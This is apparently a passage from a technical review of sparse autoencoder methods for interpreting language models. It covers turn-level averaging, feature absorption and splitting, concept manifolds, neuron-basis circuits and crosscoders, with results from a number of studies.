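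### The wrong answer and the judged comparison

One held-out turn reads "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95." The correct answer is 88. The active turn-averaged latents included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". The per-token latents were about digits and numerical reasoning, and none was about an error. The nested SAE had a latent for incorrect answers to word and number puzzles.

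Der and colleagues found this example by browsing 316,000 held-out turns and choosing cases with an instructive contrast, so it is weak evidence of how often the difference occurs. It is also unclear whether the latent represents the error or the type of puzzle. Qwen's tokens can only use earlier tokens, so no vector before the final number can record that it is wrong. Evidence of the error therefore appears only in the last few tokens, while evidence of the type of puzzle appears throughout the sentence. If chatbots in the data usually fail at such puzzles, the top examples for a puzzle latent would mostly contain wrong answers, and the labeller would probably mention them. Changing 95 to 88 would distinguish the two, because a latent for errors should then switch off.

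The other examples are less ambiguous. For an outline of a blog post on car safety, the turn-averaged latents covered the outline format, cars and regulation. The per-token latents covered the format, "the word 'design' and its inflected forms", and generic business and technical prose. The turn-averaged SAE also produced sensible descriptions of two documents of 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, which Der and colleagues selected from about 50. These documents were roughly 150 times as long as the SAE's average training example.

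The researchers ran a more systematic comparison on 2,000 held-out turns. In a matching test, the language model Claude was given a list of latent descriptions and had to pick the text it described out of ten. In a completeness test, Claude compared two such lists with a 24-field summary of the turn, with fields such as topic, tone and certainty, and chose the list that covered more. To get one list per turn from the per-token and nested SAEs, the researchers ranked latents by summed or highest activation.

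| Latents used | Right text found | Average win rate for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Per-token, highest activation | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per-token, summed | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Nested, summed | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, highest activation | 57.3% | 3.4% |

Turn-averaged latents described a text better than per-token latents, which were better at distinguishing it from other texts because a rare word identifies it. Turn-averaged latents also scored highest for completeness on a measure that used text embeddings instead of a judge, but their score was only slightly higher than that of the lowest-ranked method (0.663 to 0.617).

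The result for completeness depended on how the judge was prompted. In a check with four judge set-ups, the turn-averaged win rate was between 63% and 83% in three. It was 49%, no better than chance, in the fourth, where the experimenters had supplied the start of the judge's answer. The labelling prompts also differed, with whole turns shown for turn-averaged latents and text with individual tokens marked for the others. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the labelling and not from the dictionary.

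Turn-level latents can make attribution graphs, which estimate how latents affect one another and the output, much smaller. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, averaging over each turn cuts the number of candidate nodes across four layers from about 128,000 to 5,000. In one 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense, Der and colleagues used a turn-level graph to trace the output to a latent for jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The per-token graph instead pointed to latents labeled "chemical compound names" and "JSON". Across 300 conversations, however, the turn-averaged latents accounted for the smallest share of the model's computation and the nested latents for the largest.

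### Other assumptions about time

Der and colleagues treat the turn as the natural unit for averaging. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use chunks of 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text and vary what the SAE predicts. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average vector of its own chunk. Their Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average vector of the neighbouring chunk from the same document. The language model processes the two chunks separately so that no information leaks between them. The Cross-Chunk target assumes that the important content persists from one chunk to the next while the wording changes. A third version, Joint-Chunk, predicts both averages. In all three, a chunk of 512 tokens counts no more than one of 32, whereas an ordinary token-level loss counts every token equally, so long passages dominate.

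This comparison is cleaner than the previous one because all the SAEs had 65,536 latents and used the same billion tokens and the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and counted those whose most strongly activating contexts shared a meaning that no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. The share was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for a standard token-level SAE. They also picked one latent per dictionary to detect backtracking, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". Among backtracking passages without cue words such as "wait", the Mean-Chunk latent detected 66%, while the latents from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

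Given one chunk of a document, Cross-Chunk was the best method for finding the other chunk among a set of candidates when the two shared few words. The right chunk was in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. Some advantage was to be expected because this task closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training. But it also did best at sorting later research papers into eight fields, a task unlike its training.

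The best token-level SAE in that retrieval test was the Temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues. It still encodes one token at a time, but its loss connects neighbouring tokens. A fifth of its latents are "high-level", and an added loss term encourages these latents to be similar at adjacent tokens and different across unrelated texts. If the term only encouraged similarity, the latents could satisfy it by never changing. The method assumes that meaning stays roughly constant through a text while syntax changes from word to word.

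In Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B, probes on these latents were better than probes on other SAEs at predicting an exam question's subject and which question a token came from, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. The high-level latents also changed more smoothly, but this is expected because the training loss favours smoothness. Automatic labels did not predict the latents' activations any better. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 instead of its neighbour, accuracy on which question a token came from rose by 11 points and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10.

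Smoothness is a stronger assumption than averaging requires. Der and colleagues object to it because concept latents often fire at scattered positions, which an average can accommodate. Even so, in Wang and colleagues' comparison, the Temporal SAE detected reasoning best in the original passages, where the cue words were still present.

Lubana and colleagues make a different split. They write each vector as

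xₜ = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}

The predictable code z_p comes from an attention operation over the earlier tokens, and the novel code z_n is a sparse code for what remains. The method still assumes independence over time, but only for the novel code. In Gemma-2-2B, the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's norm on web text. On its own it explained only 17% of the variance, against 66% for the novel part, so most of the predictable part changes little.

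To see what each code captures, they split the activations by frequency into a slow half and a fast half and measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, the measure used earlier for registers.

| Code | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

Standard SAEs thus tend to capture fast-changing content more than slow-changing content, though they capture some of both. In 50 synthetic stories, predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while standard SAE codes showed little of this structure. The predictable codes also reflected the correct reading of sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb.

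However, passage-level information is not always predictable. When a text switches into French, the language is novel at the first French word and predictable soon afterwards. A researcher who reads only the predictable code may therefore miss where the switch happens.

### Information gathered at full stops and names

These methods are designed to find content that persists across tokens. Other experiments suggest that language models collect information about a passage at particular tokens. If so, a single token would be the right place to look for that information.

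Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and asked how one of the two feels about an invitation. They measured the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous", then patched in activations from a story with the opposite feelings. This reduced the gap by 38% when they patched the phrases describing the feelings without their commas, and by 37% when they patched only the two commas. Commas have no sentiment, so the model must have copied the information there. The model depended more on such summary tokens as distance increased. In a version with full stops, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases, but 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase.

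The vector at a full stop can hold much more than sentiment. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), decoders were trained to reproduce the whole preceding sentence from this vector in seven language models. Counting only word-for-word matches, they were perfect on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", typically above 85% on lists of three to five nouns, and above 50% on complex sentences. This shows that the sentence can be recovered from the vector, but not that the information is stored only there or that the model uses it. The decoders were perfect on the simple sentences even in the first layer tested, so that result does not require the model to have built an elaborate summary.

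For names, the last token seems to matter most. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) projected vectors in GPT-2 and GPT-J onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 words came from Wikipedia passages about the named subject. At the last token of the name, the share rose to nearly 50% in later layers, well above the other positions they tested. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) also found strong effects at that token in LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models, although the type of component responsible varied.

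Models differ in how much they rely on summaries at punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on logic puzzles. Then, one layer at a time, they set to zero either the vectors at full stops and question marks or all the other vectors. The punctuation vectors were necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. Zeroing most of the vectors creates a state that never occurs in normal use, so the exact counts may not mean much, but the three models clearly differed.

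Summary tokens can also mislead a labeller, as the bare floor did with the "Despair" latent. A labeller could easily choose "sentence endings" for a latent that is active at full stops after angry sentences.

### When an average hides a token

Averaging weakens a signal that is present at only one token. Suppose the vectors vary randomly along a latent's direction, independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging n tokens divides this noise by √n but divides a shift at a single token by n. The table gives the size of the averaged signal in standard deviations of the averaged noise, for Der and colleagues' average turn and for the shorter of their two long documents.

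| Signal | One affected token | Average of 168 tokens | Average of 26,920 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 5 at one token | 5 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Shift of 0.3 at every token | 0.3 | 3.9 | 49 |

Real vectors are correlated from token to token, so averaging removes less noise than it would if they were independent, but it still dilutes a brief signal in proportion to the length of the text. Signals of opposite sign can also cancel. If a review praises a film in its first half and condemns it in the second, its average sentiment may be close to a neutral review's.

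Geva and colleagues measured a small case in GPT-2's input embeddings, before any layer has acted. The best single token of a name scored 19.3% on their measure, while the average of the name's tokens scored only 4.1%. Picking the best token afterwards favours the single token, but the gap is large. Chauhan and colleagues describe a similar "dilution" inside GPT-2. The question mark in layer 4 was enough for good answers when all the other tokens were set to zero. Accuracy fell as they restored more of the other tokens while keeping the full stops at zero. Der and colleagues leave the effect of such concentration on their averages to future work.

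Every unit of analysis therefore misses some concepts. An auditor checking whether a reply leaks a password should look at single tokens, because an average over the reply could hide the leak. Mild flattery throughout a reply may be too faint to detect at any one token and show up only in the average. The nested SAE covers both scales, but a promise made in the second turn and broken in the ninth involves more than one turn. The latents for the ninth turn can reveal the broken promise only if the model's vectors there already encode the conflict.

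## Concepts spread over several sparse autoencoder latents

A researcher who has the right span of text still has to decide which latents to read. Researchers usually find one latent whose label fits the concept and treat its activation as a measure of that concept. This assumes a one-to-one mapping between concepts and latents. *C²R* (2026), a proposal for training SAEs, describes such a mapping as the ideal.

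### How the assumption follows from linearity and sparsity

The starting point is the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split it into two claims: each feature (a property the model represents) lies along a single line, and the model's vector is a sum of a few such features. In symbols,

x = Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ

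where fᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. An SAE's reconstruction has the same form, and it is natural to expect training to match the two sums term by term, with each column of the dictionary along one fᵢ.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested this on artificial data with four features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latents no longer matched those two features, although both were still linear and sparse. The derivation therefore needs the further premise that features occur more or less independently. Ordinary concepts often don't occur independently. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark, and the word "short" always starts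 with S.

### Splitting

Suppose all punctuation marks share a direction p, commas add a direction c and question marks add a direction q, so a comma's vector is p + c and a question mark's is p + q. Suppose also that p, c and q are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and that commas and question marks are equally common.

If a dictionary has only one latent for punctuation, the best column for it lies along 2p + c + q. That latent responds equally to both marks and leaves a quarter of their squared length unexplained. With two latents, the SAE can place one column along p + c and the other along p + q. It then reconstructs both marks perfectly, apart from a slight shrinkage caused by the penalty, with one latent active for each mark at √2, or about 1.41. Separate latents for p, c and q would reconstruct the marks equally well, but two would be active for each mark, with activations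 summing to 2. Because the penalty is lower for the two narrow latents, the general punctuation latent disappears and doesn't return when a third latent is added, even though p is still part of every vector.

Researchers have seen the same splitting in language models. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) cites a small SAE with one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Dorrell proves that in an optimal dictionary no latent is active only while another one is, which rules out a "comma" latent nested under a "punctuation" latent. As the dictionary widens, its latents become more specific until every direction in the data has its own. The proof doesn't account for the limits of real encoders, and its limiting case needs about N²/2 latents for N data points, far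 more than anyone trains. Still, it means that splitting is not evidence that the model lacks the general concept.

Chanin and colleagues consider splitting fairly harmless. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Both latents are easy to find, and a probe using both detects the letter much better than either latent alone.

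### Absorption

Their main concern is a failure that is harder to notice. Let f₁ be "starts with S" and f₂ be "short", again with length one and at right angles. The vector for "short" is f₁ + f₂. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which the column for "starts with S" is f₁ and the column for "short" is f₂ + δf₁, with δ between 0 and 1. On the word "short", the two activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is exact for every δ:

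(1 − δ) f₁ + (f₂ + δ f₁) = f₁ + f₂

The activations sum to 2 − δ, so the penalty is smallest at δ = 1, where the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short" and the "short" latent carries both features. In this proof, the second column can grow to a length of √2. If its length is fixed at one, as is usual, the sum still decreases steadily as δ rises to 1, but from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1.

In Gemma-2-2B, one sparse autoencoder latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector of tokens starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" latent's decoder column was only about a fifth as similar to the direction for "starts with S" as the main latent's was, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it strongly reduced the model's ability to name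 the first letter. Ablation no longer had a significant effect once the S direction was removed from the latent's decoder column.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. In the artificial data, absorption was often partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent remained weakly active alongside the specific feature's latent.

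Absorbed latents are dangerous in practice because their strongest examples look right. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a latent for female names that is inactive on "Lily" because another latent covers that name. A latent for deceptive answers could have similar gaps, and someone who read only its top examples would not know where they were. *Tree SAE* proposes learning an explicit hierarchy of latents, while *C²R* adds a loss term that rewards consistent choices of latents across inputs and reports much less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

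The "short" latent also has the opposite problem of combining two concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that many latents are approximately mixtures of a few more basic "meta-latents". Chanin and colleagues cite the example of a latent for "Einstein" that breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

### Weekdays on a circle

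Splitting and absorption can occur even if every feature is a single direction, but some features span more than one. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. No single direction then represents their order. Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate, 0.62, on the axis through Monday. The perpendicular axis separates all seven days but puts Monday between Thursday and Friday.

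Two axes are enough to represent the days of the week. Since latents cannot be negative, an SAE could cover these axes with four latents, one for each end of each axis. Their activations would sum to 1.27 on average. Seven latents, one pointing at each day, reconstruct the days just as well with a sum of exactly 1. Because this sum is lower, an SAE with enough latents will tend to learn a separate latent for each day, and none of them shows that the days form a circle.

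Engels and colleagues define a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift can divide it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible if they vary independently, and so is a set of dog breeds with one direction each. To search for irreducible features, they grouped the columns of SAEs by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and inspected the result. They found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

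To find out whether models use such circles, the researchers asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved a prompt's point on the circle to the position of another day and replaced the rest of the vector at that token with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector did. The circle found through the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. GPT-2 also has such a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing.

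Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind and could not tell whether they are rare or their method misses them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, report more, including curved arrangements of colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. They call these manifolds, meaning smooth curves or surfaces of few dimensions, and distinguish three ways an SAE can represent one:

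- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, and the same latents are active at every point on it.
- In shattering, each latent covers one stretch, and different stretches have almost no active latents in common.
- In dilution, the sets of active latents overlap, but no small group accounts for the manifold.

They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension, which indicates dilution. For the manifold of years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which were active on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

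A researcher who wants to recover the manifold from the latents has to find out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues record each latent i as active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1) and fit a model from physics, the Ising model:

P(s) ∝ exp( Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ )

Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j attract or exclude each other. Jᵢⱼ is positive for captured manifolds and negative for shattered ones, so a strong coupling of either sign suggests that two latents belong to the same group. The method recovered known groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a previously unknown one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

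Engels and colleagues based their search on cosine similarity, which failed to separate the groups in this study. The two results may be compatible. In the weekday example, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but days three apart have −0.90. A search that links neighbours into a chain can find the whole circle. Bhalla and colleagues instead compared the three best latents for a manifold, which may represent days that are far apart. They consider their own grouping a workaround too, because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings.

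### What each SAE design can find

The encoder's design also affects which concepts get a clean latent. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each design imposes its own geometry on concepts, which they derive from the set of vectors that activate a latent.

| SAE design | Where a latent is active | What a concept must be like |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | separable from the others by a flat boundary |
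| TopK | in a set of cones | separable by angle, with the same number of dimensions as the others |

A ReLU latent cannot be active for one concept alone if that concept lies between the origin and another concept in the same direction. Suppose the two concepts are at distances 1 and 2 from the origin. The latent's boundary is flat, so if the nearer concept is on the active side, either the farther concept or the origin must be too. TopK SAEs keep the same number of latents active on every input, which is a problem because some concepts need more dimensions than others. A weekday, for example, needs more than a concept that lies along a line.

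In experiments ranging from artificial data to real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that violated the SAEs' assumptions. Their own SAE, SpaDE, activates latents according to the distance between the input and learned points, and it recovered concepts that the others missed. Failing to find a latent for a concept in one type of SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

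### Four known concepts and many latents

These mechanisms predict that concepts will be spread over several latents, but not how widely. To measure this, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,884 sentences with known values of four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for these sentences.

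Most latents were sensitive to no more than one of the concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents. Probes kept improving noticeably until they had access to at least ten latents. This held for every SAE design, including SpaDE, so a better-suited geometry did not restore the one-to-one mapping. The finding that most latents were sensitive to no more than one concept is modest, though, because only four concepts were tested. A latent that combined tense with the first letter of a word would still have met that criterion.

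Other concepts are less spread out. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports that for one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, probes on a single latent averaged 76.3% accuracy over 113 tasks, and probes on five latents averaged 80.0%. This 3.7-point gain is well outside the noise Chanin measured, but it is small. On an older set of five tasks, the gain was 13 points. Chanin also points out that a concept people name may not correspond to a single feature in the model. The model might represent "is the letter L" with separate features for "is a capital L" and "is a lowercase l", in which case it would be correct for the SAE to use two latents.

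Mueller and colleagues also tested whether a latent controls only its own concept. For each value of a concept, they chose the latent with the largest estimated effect on it, set that latent to five times its maximum, and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept. Selectivity is the latent's effect on its own concept divided by the sum of its effects on the values of all other concepts. Independence is the same effect divided by the sum of the effects that other concepts' latents have on that concept. The table gives averages for two levels of correlation in the training sentences. The sparse shift autoencoder learns from differences between pairs of sentences.

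| SAE | Correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

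A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical value moves roughly half as far as the target. Some latents did much better, with selectivities above 1. The correlation in the training data made little difference in most rows, so it cannot be the main cause of the side effects.

Steering two latents at once changed a concept by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.93). The latents thus hardly interact, yet each still affects several concepts, so having separate directions does not establish that they have separate functions. The experiments used simple sentences and small models, and steered with activations five times the maximum, which is far outside normal use. The results are therefore weak evidence of how large the side effects of gentler steering would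 be in a large model.

### Computation in single neurons

All of this work takes for granted that neurons are the wrong unit and that researchers need a learned dictionary. Two studies from 2026 question that. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the units by attribution, kept the top ones and replaced all others with their averages. If m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

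F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the intact model and ∅ the model with every unit replaced. A perfect circuit scores 1, and ablating the circuit itself should bring the score down to 0.

Earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP block. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside it, where the neuron axes have a special status, and needed circuits only about a hundredth as large. With an attribution method that treats the nonlinear steps as linear around the current input, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, which matched circuits made of SAE latents.

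Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 neurons with high attribution, they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the top answer as expected. Across 50 questions of this type, steering a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. They acknowledge that full circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

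Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined transcoders, which are dictionaries that read the input of an MLP block and reconstruct its output. They call a transcoder latent a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Because a neuron's activation in these models can be positive or negative, they count each sign as a separate unit.

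Neuron features appeared in all 13 public transcoders studied, which were for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of Gemma 3, they made up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest, but accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all latent activations. They were rare in early layers.

Three tests suggest that neuron features are the latents most closely tied to the model. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders from different random starts, most latents that appeared in both were neuron features. Widening the dictionary from about 32,000 to a million latents raised the number of recurring latents from 9,800 to 22,000, close to the 20,480 signed neurons in the layer. They also compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which are matrices of how each output responds to a small change in each input. The similarity was about 0.3 with all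 latents, about the same with neuron features alone, and 0.05 with only the other latents. Finally, in one type of transcoder, the other latents often stayed close to their random starting directions.

Dictionaries can isolate some concepts that individual neurons don't. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. In the layer examined, Gemma 3 4B has no single neuron for "red". It uses three neurons that also respond to other things, but transcoder latents that combine two to four neurons isolate the colour.

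### How far the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate where a concept is stored from where the model computes with it. The weekday circles are in the residual stream, while the neuron studies concern the inside of MLP blocks. A circuit of 200 neurons for singular and plural verbs is sparse, but like a set of ten latents for sentiment, it doesn't map one concept to one unit. Neurons also have clear meanings mainly at their highest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are harder to interpret than transcoder latents over the full range of activations.

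Two of their case studies contain both patterns. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, which respond periodically to the numbers and write to a small shared subspace. Ablating the transcoder latents that match these neurons cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The computation has a compact location, but it represents a number through several periodic responses. In the other case, latents that are active at particular positions along a line of text help a model predict line breaks. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight such latents followed the response of a single neuron. In this case, the model's own neurons divide a continuous quantity into ranges, so the SAE does not always cause this kind of fragmentation.

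The main disagreement is about latents that match no neuron and change from one training run to the next. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that the model uses most of them. Bhalla and colleagues expect such instability even when an SAE is right, because many different sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well. Retraining cannot distinguish these explanations. The Jacobian test supports the first, but it covers only small changes to the input of an MLP block. Nobody has yet run it on SAEs of the residual stream, where the manifolds were found.

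## Features and computations that span layers

A dictionary trained on one layer can show that a feature is present there, but not how the model computed it. Every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so different earlier computations can produce the same direction at a given layer.

### Three histories of one direction

Suppose an SAE on layer 5 has a latent for French text, with direction f, and the vector at some token contains exactly f. At least three histories fit this observation:

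- The feature persists. Layer 2 added f, and no later layer has cancelled it.
- Several layers built the feature jointly. Layers 3, 4 and 5 each estimated from the text whether it is French, and each added f/3. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition, because the layers act like one large MLP whose neurons happen to sit in different blocks.
- The network computed the feature in several steps. Layer 3 added another direction e, which marks accented letters, and layer 5 read e and added f.

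Training a separate SAE on every layer helps only partly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate dictionaries can learn the same persistent direction repeatedly. The survey cites an example from Anthropic in which a dictionary covering all layers condensed a seven-step chain into its first layer.

We can tell a joint feature from a multi-step computation by testing whether a later layer reads and transforms what an earlier one wrote. Let u be the output of the earlier MLP block and h the input of the later one. In the later block, we compute MLP(h − u) instead of MLP(h), but leave u in the residual stream for every other layer. This cuts only the connection between the two blocks. If layers 3 and 5 contribute to f independently, layer 5 still adds its f/3, but if layer 5 needs e from layer 3, it no longer adds f. Ablating layer 5 entirely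 would be a worse test, because f would weaken or disappear in both cases.

Amplification is an intermediate case. Layer 5 may read a weak f and add more of it, so blocking that input lowers the layer's output even though the layer computes nothing new. If u is roughly at right angles to what the later block adds, the later block is not just amplifying u.

### Crosscoders and the layers they depend on

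A crosscoder is a single dictionary for several layers. Anthropic researchers proposed it in 2024 to avoid learning persistent features repeatedly. It computes

z = ReLU( Σ_ℓ E_ℓ h_ℓ + b ),  ĥ_ℓ = D_ℓ z + c_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ. Each latent has one activation but a separate reading direction and writing direction for every layer. Training minimises the squared error averaged over the layers, with a penalty or a limit on the number of active latents. A feature that persists through eight layers then needs one latent instead of eight.

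Shi and colleagues report that on an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than per-layer SAEs with the same total number of latents. But at large scale, it needed about twice as much training computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Some of its latents wrote to most layers, in directions that changed gradually from layer to layer. This is consistent with several layers building a feature together, but also with one layer forming it and later layers amplifying it.

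The lengths of a latent's writing directions are the usual evidence that it spans layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, turn them into a measure called norm coherence:

norm coherence of latent i = Σ_ℓ ‖dᵢ,ℓ‖ / max_ℓ ‖dᵢ,ℓ‖

where dᵢ,ℓ is the latent's column in D_ℓ. With L layers, the value runs from 1, if the latent writes to a single layer, to L, if it writes equally strongly to all of them.

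Their alternative, functional coherence, depends on what the latent reads. They replace the input from one layer with zeros and record the average relative change in the latent's activation:

sᵢ,ℓ = E[ |zᵢ − zᵢ(without layer ℓ)| / (zᵢ + ε) ]

functional coherence of latent i = Σ_ℓ sᵢ,ℓ / max_ℓ sᵢ,ℓ

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose that removing one layer lowers a latent's activation by 90%, while removing any one of the other seven lowers it by 10%. The functional coherence is (0.9 + 0.7)/0.9, or about 1.8, even if the latent writes equally to all eight layers.

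Real crosscoders look much like this example. Demou and colleagues trained them with 16,384 latents on eight positions in the middle layers of four language models. In Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence only about 2. They conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features.

The gap alone doesn't prove this. If a feature persists unchanged through eight layers, a latent can read it at one layer and correctly write it to all eight. Even a feature that several layers build together is complete in the residual stream after the last of them, so a latent could read it there. Functional coherence measures which layers the dictionary depends on, and the network may form the feature in different layers.

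The probing results are stronger evidence of a problem. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over six tasks such as recognising the topic of a news story. The right-hand columns give results for two versions of the proposed fix.

| Model | Per-layer SAE | Crosscoder | Shared factors | Shared factors and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
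| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Demou and colleagues trace the failure to the training objective. A standard crosscoder has independent matrices for each layer, and its loss is a sum of separate errors, so nothing rewards a latent for reading several layers. Their fmxcoder (factorized masked crosscoder) links the layers by building every weight from shared factors:

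E(j, i, ℓ) = Tr( A_j B_i C_ℓ )

This is the weight from entry j of the vector at layer ℓ to latent i. A_j, B_i and C_ℓ are small matrices, and Tr sums the diagonal of their product. Since all latents share A and C, changing how one latent uses a layer also affects the others. The decoder has the same form.

The other change is random layer masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero, but the fmxcoder still has to reconstruct the true vectors at all eight layers. A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is masked.

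Together, the changes roughly doubled functional coherence. Shared factors alone did not raise it, although they gave the best probing scores in all four models. The gain in probing therefore can't come from latents that depend on more layers. Part of the rise in coherence results from the training method, because masking trains the crosscoder to withstand the same operation used to measure coherence.

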